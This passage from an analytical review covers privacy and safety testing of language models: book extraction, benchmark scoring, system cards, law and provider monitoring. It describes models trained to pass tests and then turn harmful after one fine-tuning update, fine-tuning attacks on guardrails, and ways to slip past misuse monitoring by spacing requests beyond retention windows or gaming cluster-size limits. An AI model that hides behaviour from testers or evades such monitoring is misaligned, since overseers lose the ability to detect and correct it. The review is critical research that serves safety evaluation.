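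The revision also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Text that the models generated from summaries of one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated book. But those summaries did not contain the second book's characters or events, so the comparison does not measure how many short matches a summary of the right book would produce. The revised study found almost no correlation between how closely a summary matched its excerpt and the longest run that a model reproduced. This supports treating the long runs as memorized text, which Cooper already accepts, but leaves the short ones in doubt. The study still lacks a control set of books published after the models were trained.

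Output that matched a different passage from the one summarized in the prompt is better evidence of recall, because the prompt could hardly have supplied those words. Such output made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* attributes the effect to fine-tuning on text that the models had already seen in pretraining. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about as much effect as training on Murakami's, while training on newly generated stories had much less. However, Cooper points out that after training on those stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 still reproduced runs of 64 and 90 words from *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on text seen in pretraining may therefore help, but it is apparently not essential, unless these two models could already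 produce such runs before fine-tuning.

Cost also limits how much text an attacker can extract. Cooper estimates that generating GPT-4o's answers for the 81 test books cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. The attacker also needs a copy of the book to write the summaries and to pick the matching fragments out of the output. The method can help researchers investigate what a model has stored, but it is not a practical way to obtain a book without paying for it.

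### Models built to fail after one update

A model that passes its tests could, in principle, be one training step away from failing them. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, built such models on purpose. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to minimise the sum

L(θ; good answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; B); bad answers),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and B for a batch of 32 harmless instruction examples. The first term rewards good behaviour now. The second computes what the weights would be after one step of size η on the harmless batch, and rewards bad behaviour at that point.

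For the privacy test, the bad answers revealed facts about TOFU's invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. For the safety test, they gave help with harmful requests. These are the results for Llama, with the safety figures from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that was not in the training data:

| Model | Update | Safe answers | Score on forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
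| Ordinary | None | 97.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Harmless instructions | 97.3% | 0% |
| Fragile | None | 95.4% | 0% |
| Fragile | Harmless instructions | 8.5% | 100% |
| Fragile | School mathematics | 92.3% | 0% |

Bakman and colleagues also prove that no amount of testing can certify that a model will withstand an update, because two models can give identical answers to every question and still react differently to the same training. For example, a model with only two weights might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The output equals the input if both weights are 1, but also if w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, so testing could not tell these two models apart.

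In a training step, each weight changes in proportion to the other. Suppose a step subtracts 0.01 × w₂ from w₁ and 0.01 × w₁ from w₂. In the first model, both weights fall from 1 to 0.99, so the model now multiplies its input by about 0.98. In the second model, w₁ falls from 10 to 9.999 and w₂ falls from 0.1 to 0, so every output is zero. Large models have far more ways to arrange their weights without changing their answers, and Bakman and colleagues show that the amount of behaviour that can be hidden in a model this way can grow with the number of weights.

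The experiment shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues chose the bad answers in advance and trained the models to give them after the update. The privacy test used the same facts as this training, so the 100% result is less surprising than the failure on unseen harmful requests. The ordinary models barely changed after the same update. Even the fragile models mostly kept behaving well after a step on mathematics problems, and the method failed when the step was one tenth as large.

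The proof applies to testers who can only query the model. Someone with the weights can apply a planned update to a copy and rerun the tests, which would have exposed these models if the trial data resembled the real update. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service can do the equivalent by testing the fine-tuned model instead of relying on the original's published scores.

### Does leaked safety data weaken safeguards?

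Leaks could also affect safety if a model reveals the examples that taught it to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning damages a model's guardrails more when the new data resembles the original safety data. They recommend keeping the safety data confidential, because anyone who obtained it could look for similar but harmless-looking examples to fine-tune on.

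Open models reveal some of their post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* drew a million outputs from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with its 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Matching by meaning found at least ten times as many copies as matching by wording. A smaller OLMo model trained on the extracted data did about as well as the original on most benchmarks, though it scored lower on following instructions (0.50 versus 0.66).

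That result supports the argument less than it seems to. In the study, "alignment data" means any data that steers a model's behaviour, including mathematics problems, and the study does not show how much of the recovered data concerned safety. Mathematics questions also tend to follow templates, so two can be close in meaning without one being copied from the other. Comparing the outputs with similar examples the model had not seen would show how often this happens. The attack also requires control over the markers that structure a chat, which companies with closed models do not normally give to users.

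To test the effect of similarity, Hsiung and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to a later task, the 5,000 least similar, or the full set of about 7,700. They then fine-tuned each version on the task and measured the share of harmful answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Most similar | Least similar | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests for lists | 74.3% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
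| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 44.7% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| SAMSum, summaries of chats | 39.0% | 35.7% | 29.7% |

The effect is small, and it is reversed for the harmful examples. Judging by the percentages, each score seems to be based on about 300 answers. If so, chance alone could produce a gap of five points. But the direction is fairly consistent. Without added defences, the most similar data gave the worse result in 15 of 16 comparisons across two model sizes and two amounts of safety data.

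The larger model, Llama 2 13B, had bigger gaps, including 80.3% against 70.0% on the chat summaries. But its versions with the most similar safety data already gave more harmful answers before the later fine-tuning, averaging 16.7% against 10.3%. More than half of the ten-point gap may therefore have existed before that fine-tuning.

Hsiung and colleagues did not test the attack that the argument describes. They fixed the tasks and varied the safety data, whereas an attacker would face fixed safety data and choose the fine-tuning examples. It is also unclear why an attacker would need to know the safety data, since with the full safety set, 100 openly harmful examples chosen without that knowledge raised the share of harmful answers from 3.3% to 64.0%.

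Secrecy would matter most for a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model and screens out harmful examples, because an attacker would then need data that looks harmless. But the extraction method does not work directly on closed models. For developers, the table supports using the full safety set, a simpler measure than secrecy, because it gave better protection on every task than either selection from it.

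### Adding privacy examples to preference training

Developers could try to improve privacy and safety together by including both in preference training. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) tests this with two small Gemma models. Its method, Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing, starts with 500 pairs of answers about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness. It then adds 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs, in which the preferred answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected answer reveals it.

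They measured privacy by the average log-probability per token of the hidden part of each identifier, so a lower score means that the model is less likely to produce it. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they measured how often the model gave the better of two answers a higher probability. These are the results for the model with 2 billion parameters, averaged over three runs:

| Privacy pairs added | Identifier score | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
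|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.3 | 61.1% | 44.4% |
| 269 | −11.8 | 61.6% | 43.1% |
| 538 | −12.6 | 60.9% | 43.1% |
| 1,076 | −31.9 | 59.8% | 48.9% |

The identifier scores do not show that the training reduced memorisation. The model without privacy pairs was never trained on the identifiers, so it could not have memorised them. The other models encountered them only in rejected answers, and learned to give them a lower probability than a model with no knowledge of them would. As with excessive unlearning, an unusually low probability could itself reveal that an identifier was in the training data. A fairer test would start with a model that had memorised the identifiers, and include new identifiers to check whether the model had learned to protect private details in general.

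The effect on safety is uncertain. As Yang and colleagues added privacy pairs, the smaller model's (270 million parameters) harmlessness score fell steadily from 46.1% to 42.7%, a difference of about five of the 150 test pairs. The larger model's score fell slightly and then rose, with wide variation between runs at the highest setting. Both models scored below 50% throughout, so they favoured the more harmful answer more often than not. Helpfulness changed little in either model.

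Every model received 100 training steps, so adding privacy pairs left fewer steps for the other two goals. At the highest setting, privacy pairs made up just over half of the pool. Any loss of harmlessness could therefore come from less training on it rather than from a conflict between privacy and safety. Replacing the privacy pairs with the same number of neutral ones would distinguish between these explanations.

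Membership inference gave a similarly misleading overall result. On the larger model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.804 without privacy pairs to 0.596 at the highest setting, at least partly because the test now included privacy pairs, on which the attack did no better than chance. The AUC was still 0.806 for the helpfulness pairs alone and 0.813 for the harmlessness pairs, so people whose conversations were in the original preference data would have been no safer.

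## What joint scores of privacy and safety show

The experiments in the previous section changed one model and measured the result. Other studies test many finished models to see whether those that do well on safety also do well on privacy. The largest such study, which Deniz and colleagues reported in August 2026, covered 121 models. It used aiXamine, the platform whose definitions of safety, security and privacy failures appear in the first section.

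### How aiXamine scores a model

aiXamine has 46 tests, which feed into nine scores: adversarial robustness, code security, fairness, hallucination, jailbreak robustness, privacy, robustness to unfamiliar writing styles, over-refusal and safety alignment. Most tests record the percentage of acceptable answers. Tests with other units need converting. For example, one privacy test produces a correlation r between −1 and 1, which becomes 50 × (r + 1). Each of the nine scores is the plain average of its tests, and the overall score is the plain average of the nine. Higher is always better, so a high over-refusal score means that the model refuses few harmless requests.

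Equal weighting can hide a large difference in one score. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 81.8, although its privacy score of 69.4 was 21.7 points below GPT-4o's. Privacy counts for a ninth of the total, so this gap lowered GPT-5's overall score by only 2.4 points, and it still finished 3.8 points ahead of GPT-4o. The ranking also depends on the weights. Among the 15 leading models, GPT-4o came seventh with equal weights, first with weights chosen for research use and 14th with weights for a coding assistant.

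In nearly every test, the model gave one greedily decoded answer to each prompt, so the scores miss rarer failures. Deniz and colleagues last tested the commercial models in November and December 2025. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, have since appeared, so the rankings are out of date.

### Is privacy unrelated to safety?

Ignoring signs, privacy's correlations with the other eight scores average 0.13, and Deniz and colleagues call privacy "near-orthogonal" to them, meaning almost unrelated. But its correlation with safety alignment is 0.38, so a straight-line relationship between the two accounts for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variance in either score.

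The other seven correlations must therefore average about 0.09. With about 100 models and unrelated scores, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.08. "Near-orthogonal" fairly describes those seven as a group, but not the correlation with safety alignment.

The study's evidence for a "safety tax" is a correlation of −0.39 between jailbreak robustness and over-refusal scores, which means that models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests. This correlation is almost the same size as the 0.38 correlation, so it would be inconsistent to count one as a trade-off and dismiss the other. Neither is strong enough to predict how an individual model will behave. GPT-5, for instance, scored 90.2 on jailbreak robustness and 87.9 on over-refusal.

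### How many models are behind the correlation?

Deniz and colleagues describe the correlations as based on more than 5,000 results, but most of those are separate tests of the same models. A correlation between two scores has one data point per model. The published 95% confidence interval for the link between privacy and safety alignment, 0.20 to 0.54, makes it possible to estimate how many models there were. The usual method converts r to

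z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. With n = 5,000, the interval would be 0.36 to 0.40, and with n = 121 it would be 0.22 to 0.52. The published interval fits about 98 models, as do those for the other correlations. Some models may have lacked a complete set of scores.

The number of independent data points is even lower than 98, because many of the models are closely related. Across the 42 models in the paper's extended table, the correlation between privacy and safety alignment is 0.44. Without the five Qwen3.5 models that have at least 4 billion parameters, it falls to 0.17.

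Those five models also reveal a problem with the safety score. It averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers them safely, and two that use moderation software to scan the model's output for harmful language. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 99.5 on the seven refusal tests but scored only 42.2 and 31.4 on the two output scans. Recalculating the correlation with privacy from the published scores of the top 20 models gives these results:

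| Models | All nine safety tests | Seven refusal tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.88 | −0.23 |
| Top 20 without the five Qwen3.5 models | 0.55 | 0.40 |

These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models, and the top 20 are not a random sample. But if the correlation describes a general relationship between privacy and safety, it should not change sign when two of the nine tests are left out.

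In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found the same problem when they checked aiXamine against newly written safety prompts. Models' ranking by aiXamine's safety score was unrelated to their ranking on the new prompts (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was −0.016). When they calculated aiXamine's score from only its seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670.

### What the privacy score averages

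The privacy score gives equal weight to four tests, which Deniz and colleagues described in their first aiXamine paper in 2025:

- **Email recall.** The model receives the name of someone in the Enron emails and has to complete the person's address. The score is the share of answers that do not give the correct address.
- **Legal text.** The model continues extracts from cases at the European Court of Human Rights from which the testers removed a name, date or place. A judge model counts exact and partial matches as leaks.
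- **Privacy-sensitive requests.** The model receives requests for details such as bank accounts and home addresses, with and without a reminder about privacy policy. It passes if it refuses.
- **Privacy judgments.** The model rates how well various uses of information meet people's expectations, and the score measures its correlation with human ratings.

Only the first two tests can detect memorisation, and neither includes the matched controls that would rule out guessing. The third measures refusal, and the fourth measures agreement with human opinion. A program that refused every request and rated the scenarios at random would score 100 on the first three tests and about 50 on the fourth. Its average of about 87.5 would be higher than those of all but two of the 42 models in the extended table.

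The four parts also explain the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Effect on privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email recall | 96.3 | 10.0 | −21.6 |
| Legal text | 86.7 | 88.5 | +0.5 |
| Privacy-sensitive requests | 98.8 | 97.5 | −0.3 |
| Privacy judgments | 82.7 | 81.4 | −0.3 |

Almost all of the drop comes from one test on one collection of emails. The study's "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, so the comparison isn't between two full-sized models.

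GPT-5 mini gave the correct email address in 88.5% of answers when the prompt contained no examples, far more than one would expect from memorisation. In the reinforcement-learning experiment described earlier, which excluded addresses with an obvious pattern, DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 15.5% of addresses before extra training. QCRI, the Qatari institute that runs aiXamine, doesn't mention such a filter in its description of the email test, so many of GPT-5 mini's answers may be guesses based on Enron's usual address format.

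Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 91.5 to 2.0 when the prompt included five real names and addresses. Those examples cannot have added hundreds of other addresses to the model's weights, but they may have shown it the format, made it less likely to refuse, or both. Testing the models with invented Enron employees would show how often each can guess the format, and counting refusals would show how much of GPT-4o's high score came from declining to answer.

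### Equal scores, different risks

Suppose testers ask two models for 100 people's addresses. Model A has memorised 80 of them and refuses 90% of requests, whether or not it has memorised the address. Model B has memorised eight and never refuses, so it invents wrong addresses for the other 92.

| Address stored? | Request refused? | Model A | Model B | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72 | 0 | Safe |
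| Yes | No | 8 | 8 | Leak |
| No | Yes | 18 | 0 | Safe |
| No | No | 2 | 92 | Safe |

Both models reveal eight addresses and score 92. If a jailbreak or later fine-tuning removed the refusals, Model A would reveal 80 addresses and Model B would still reveal eight. But Model B may send people to strangers' homes.

More refusal training could raise both a model's privacy score and its safety score without removing any addresses from its weights. Deleting addresses from the training data would raise the privacy score but leave the safety score unchanged. The correlation between the two scores therefore depends partly on which of these methods developers use.

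QCRI's project page *LLM Evals For Safety, Security, and Privacy* lists two of these distinctions as unfinished work: separating privacy awareness from resistance to extraction, and safety from a general tendency to refuse.

### A different privacy test, a different ranking

The new privacy test in *SSP-Bench* gives the model a medical or legal document containing invented personal details. The model then performs one of six tasks, such as summarising the document, redacting it or answering database-style queries about it. Any targeted detail that appears word for word in the output counts as a leak. GPT-5 withheld the details in 52.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 47.0%, although GPT-4o scored higher on the old test. DeepSeek-R1 fell from second place on the old test to 11th on the new one, among the 14 models in the published table.

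The new test measures leakage from the prompt instead of from training data, so these results do not contradict the old ones. Across the 14 models, the new privacy and safety scores have a correlation of −0.04. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.56 to 0.50, and is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

An average of the six tasks is hard to interpret too. Models leaked details in 93.9% of cases when asked to paraphrase a document, but in 14.9% of cases when answering database-style queries. GPT-5's rates were 93.4% and 0%. A doctor who asks for a paraphrase of a patient record may well want it to include the patient's name. Under contextual integrity, whether including the name is a violation depends on who will receive the paraphrase, but Deniz and colleagues always count it as a leak.

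### What the correlations say about safety training

Deniz and colleagues conclude that standard safety alignment does not address privacy, but a correlation across finished models cannot establish this. Suppose every developer used the same safety training, and it added ten points to every model's safety and privacy scores. The differences between models would stay the same, so the correlation would not change, even though the training had improved privacy. Conversely, companies that spend heavily on safety training may also filter personal data more carefully, which would produce a correlation even if the training had no effect on leaks.

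Test noise makes the correlation between privacy and safety scores look weaker than it is. If 70% of the variance in each score reflects real differences between models and the rest is noise, the observed correlation is 0.7 times the true one. A true correlation of 0.54 would then appear as 0.38. Overlap between the tests makes the correlation look stronger, because refusing raises both scores.

The claim that more capable models have worse privacy is based on seven pairs of older and newer models. Privacy scores fell in six of them, although the Gemini pair dropped by only 0.21 points. Several pairs differ in more than their generation. For example, one compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with a much larger Llama 4 model. Deniz and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is not inevitable, since privacy improved from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

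One comparison in the study comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because it involves two models with the same architecture: Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The retrained version scored 73.4 on safety, compared with 96.6 for the original, and 73.5 on privacy, compared with 78.6. Privacy may have fallen less than safety because the retrained model had become worse at following instructions and so failed to produce the addresses. Its score for handling unfamiliar writing styles was only 10.0, compared with 79.4 for the original.

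### How other benchmarks define privacy

Three other widely used benchmarks cover both privacy and safety, but they do not measure the same thing. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Its privacy tests covered leaks from both training data and earlier parts of a conversation.

TrustLLM followed in 2024. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research on trustworthy language models, lists eight dimensions in TrustLLM's framework, including privacy, transparency and accountability. The TrustLLM benchmark tests 16 models on six dimensions, according to *TrustLDM* (2026). aiXamine took its privacy-sensitive requests from TrustLLM, so this part of TrustLLM's privacy assessment rewards refusal.

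Neither benchmark is a good guide to current models. *SSP-Bench* excluded both from its comparison because they had no results for models released after 2024. TrustLLM's successor, TrustGen, described in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), keeps privacy as one of six dimensions. TrustGen varies the format, length or wording of its test questions, which makes memorised answers less useful but does not change what the questions measure.

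*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety benchmark for the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark treats privacy as one of 12 hazards, alongside others such as violent crime and defamation, and tests whether a system resists prompts designed to elicit each one. MLCommons currently offers version 1.0 of the safety benchmark and a draft version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark.

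The safety benchmark covers only single prompts and replies, so it cannot detect an agent that sends a secret to the wrong person after ten steps. A group of safety models grades the replies. The grades are relative, except for the top one. A system rated "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as a reference system, while for one rated "Excellent", fewer than 0.1% of answers are violating. A good privacy grade therefore means the system handled privacy-related prompts well compared with its peers. It does not measure how much personal data the model has stored.

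Some benchmarks treat different aspects of privacy separately. *MultiTrust* (2024), which tests models that process images and text, divides privacy into awareness (recognising that information is private) and leakage. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models, distinguishes leakage of training data from leakage of personal details.

### A better joint test

Researchers need to test the same model before and after safety training to find out how that training affects privacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes an experiment of this kind on image classifiers, in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner targeted fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time and measured the effect on the others. Differential privacy improved privacy on all four datasets but reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points, and no method improved all four properties.

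A similar experiment on a language model could use canaries:

1. The researchers create 400 records of invented people, each with a random code, and pick 200 at random. They train a base model further on text that includes those 200, then teach it to follow instructions.
2. They save this model and make two copies. One receives safety training, and the other receives the same amount of training on neutral examples.
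3. They ask all three versions for the codes in plain words, then try a prefix attack and measure the probability of each correct code. The 200 unused records show how often guessing succeeds.
4. They also measure harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and leaks from documents in the prompt, and report each result separately.
5. They repeat the training with different random seeds and on models from other families.

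Suppose plain requests reveal 40 codes before the extra training, 36 after neutral training and 6 after safety training. Safety training has then prevented about 30 more leaks than neutral training. If the prefix attack still recovers 60 codes from every version, the safety-trained model withholds codes from plain requests but still stores them. If the attack recovers 60 codes after neutral training and only 20 after safety training, the safety training has also made the codes harder to extract.

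A third copy, trained to protect personal details, would show whether privacy training changes the rate of harmful answers. The experiment requires control over training, so outsiders could run it only on open models.

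## What developers report, what the law requires and what monitoring stores

Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish for information about closed models. Developers usually release a system card or technical report with each major model, describing its training, tests and safeguards. These documents cover safety in detail but contain much less about privacy.

### Tests in system cards

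OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on harmful requests, younger users, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and alignment. Its first nine chapters have no headings on memorisation, membership inference or requests for personal data. OpenAI filtered the training data partly to reduce personal information, but the section on training gives no figure for how much remained.

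OpenAI released a system card for GPT-6.2 in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the card's main findings, including unfavourable ones such as weaker resistance to jailbreaks and more signs of evaluation awareness. None of these findings concerns personal data.

Anthropic's latest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comments on the card's chapters about biological and cyber threats, harmful requests, agents and alignment. The commentary has no heading on memorisation or personal data either, but it concentrates on what is new, so the card could include a routine privacy test that the commentary doesn't mention.

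Some older reports did include memorisation. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 gave results for extraction tests, and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, measured word-for-word memorisation. Newer models have replaced both. For the two 2026 cards, this comparison goes by headings:

| Kind of test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
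| Memorisation | No heading | No heading in the commentary | Reported | Reported |
| Membership inference | No heading | No heading in the commentary | Not reported | Not reported |
| Disclosure by agents | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Theft of private data through prompt injection | Not reported |
| Refusing requests for personal data | No heading | No heading in the commentary | No separate section | No separate section |
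| Safety | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |

A developer may count refusals of requests for personal data within a broader category of harmful requests, so a report without a separate heading for these refusals may still include them in its results.

Prompt-injection results are also a poor substitute for a leakage rate, because an agent can leak when nobody is attacking it. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal test. If each attack had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. But GPT-6 Astra leaked on 36.9% of AgentCIScope's specially selected tasks without being attacked.

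Developers may run tests that they don't report. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a tool it built to find and mask personal information in training data. A company that builds such a tool may well test how much its models still memorise, and withhold the results because they could help attackers or people suing the company. Only the developer or someone with inside access can confirm whether a test took place.

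The results of outside tests can also stay private for a while. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading screening when its external biological filters were switched off. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The public account appeared on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release.

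### Data-protection law and the anonymity of a model

Two groups of laws apply to these failures. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a developer would have fewer duties if a trained model legally counted as anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They have to decide case by case, and two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

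- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that give only probable answers
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board gives no numerical threshold, but the number of attempts an attack needs is clearly relevant. A model that outputs an address after seven attempts is hard to call anonymous, while a passage that would take 10²¹ attempts to extract is much less of a concern. Access also matters, because anyone can inspect and fine-tune the weights of an open model.

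The opinion lists evidence that regulators can consider, including how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used differential privacy, and how well the model resists membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction attacks. This gives developers a legal reason to run the tests described in earlier sections. But further training can make the results out of date, as it would have with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Enron addresses.

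If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR still applies to it. The developer needs a legal basis for processing the data and has duties on accuracy, deletion and security. An organisation that suffers a personal data breach must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting this duty to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

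### Safety laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Developers must also look for other risks of comparable scale, including risks to fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on reporting incidents, reporting on models and consulting outside experts.

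California's SB 53 focuses more narrowly on catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

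| Failure | Data-protection law | Frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recites a stranger's memorised address | Covered, and evidence against anonymity | Normally not covered |
| An attack identifies people's records in the training data | Evidence against anonymity | Normally not covered |
| A hospital's agent emails a diagnosis to the wrong person | Usually a breach that the hospital must handle | Normally not covered |
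| A chatbot invents an address for a real person | May violate the duty of accuracy | Normally not covered |
| An agent breaks into a server that holds no personal data | Not covered | Depends on the harm and on the law's definition of an incident |

Under the European rules, a very large leak could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 has no such clause, so a leak of a million medical records would count under that law only if it also met one of its other conditions.

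The break-in at the Medicare portal shows that an incident can fall outside both groups of laws. If a similar agent had operated in the EU, the GDPR would not have required breach notification for non-personal statistics. California's definition would probably cover a break-in that injured nobody only if it were part of a catastrophe, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

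The laws also differ in what becomes public. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their safety assessments, whereas the GDPR mostly requires them to keep records that they can show a regulator. The AI Act requires a public summary of training data, including the main websites the developer scraped, but people cannot tell from it whether their own page was included. These rules may help explain why system cards contain a lot about catastrophic risk but little about memorisation.

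### How long providers keep conversations

A provider has to examine conversations to detect misuse, and it often keeps them for later checks. Any stored conversation can leak, end up in court or be read by an employee.

Mireshghallah and Li listed the main providers' rules in September 2025. Anthropic had just begun using consumer chats for training unless users opted out. It kept chats for up to five years, or 30 days for users who opted out. If a classifier flagged a prompt, Anthropic could keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default. It kept human-reviewed chats for three years, even if the user deleted them. A thumbs up or down could extend storage to three years at Google and ten at Anthropic.

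One entry on that list soon went out of date. A US court had ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats indefinitely, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The order stopped applying to new chats in late September 2025, and OpenAI resumed deleting chats within 30 days of a user's request, with exceptions for legal and security reasons.

Storing flagged conversations for longer can affect many innocent users. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, and that a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the conversations kept for longer are harmless. These may still concern sensitive subjects, because a classifier is most likely to misread conversations about such subjects.

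### The dispute over business customers

The largest changes since 2025 affect businesses. Many had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic now argue that checking requests one at a time misses some attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a software weakness in one conversation and, in another, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest a cyberattack.

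Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026), only a small group of approved staff can read the data, and a tamper-proof log records every review. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular. It later planned to let companies with zero-retention agreements store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until that system was ready, it would exempt eligible customers from retention for Fable 5 and 5.1. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November, still lists 30-day retention as a condition of using Fable models.

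An attacker can avoid detection by spreading requests over a longer time than the system keeps its records. If someone sends three related requests on days 0, 20 and 40, a system that keeps records for 30 days never holds all three at once. A longer retention period would catch this attack, but the provider would also have to store every other customer's data for longer.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. An automated system examines related conversations together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity but does not see the text. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversations, for example to appeal.

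"Zero retention" still has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. Some functions, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, keep data even when a customer has a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after giving written notice. Under one replacement scheme, it stores the content in encrypted logs that staff cannot read unless the law requires it. Under another, used only to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read conversations that classifiers have flagged.

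By default, OpenAI keeps other business API users' monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if needed to prevent harm. The new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web.

### Studying conversations in groups

A provider can also look for patterns without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. It works roughly as follows:

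1. Clio takes a sample of conversations, and a language model extracts features from each one, such as the language and the user's task. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts the task descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A language model writes a title and summary for each cluster, again without private details.
4. Clio removes clusters that come from too few users or conversations.
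5. A model checks the remaining summaries for private information, and Clio arranges the approved clusters into broader topics for analysts to explore.

Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

The system reduces what analysts see, but the provider must still store the original conversations long enough to process them. Its protection depends on models following instructions and has no mathematical guarantee. An error in the first step can let a private detail through to the next, and the final check may miss it.

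The minimum cluster size can also fail to protect users from an attacker who creates conversations. Suppose a cluster needs 50 accounts, and an attacker uses 49 to describe the same rare illness in the same small town. If the cluster appears in published results, the attacker learns that at least one other person wrote something similar. The summary might include a detail that only this person supplied. Differential privacy could limit the influence of any one user, but the added noise would hide some rare patterns.

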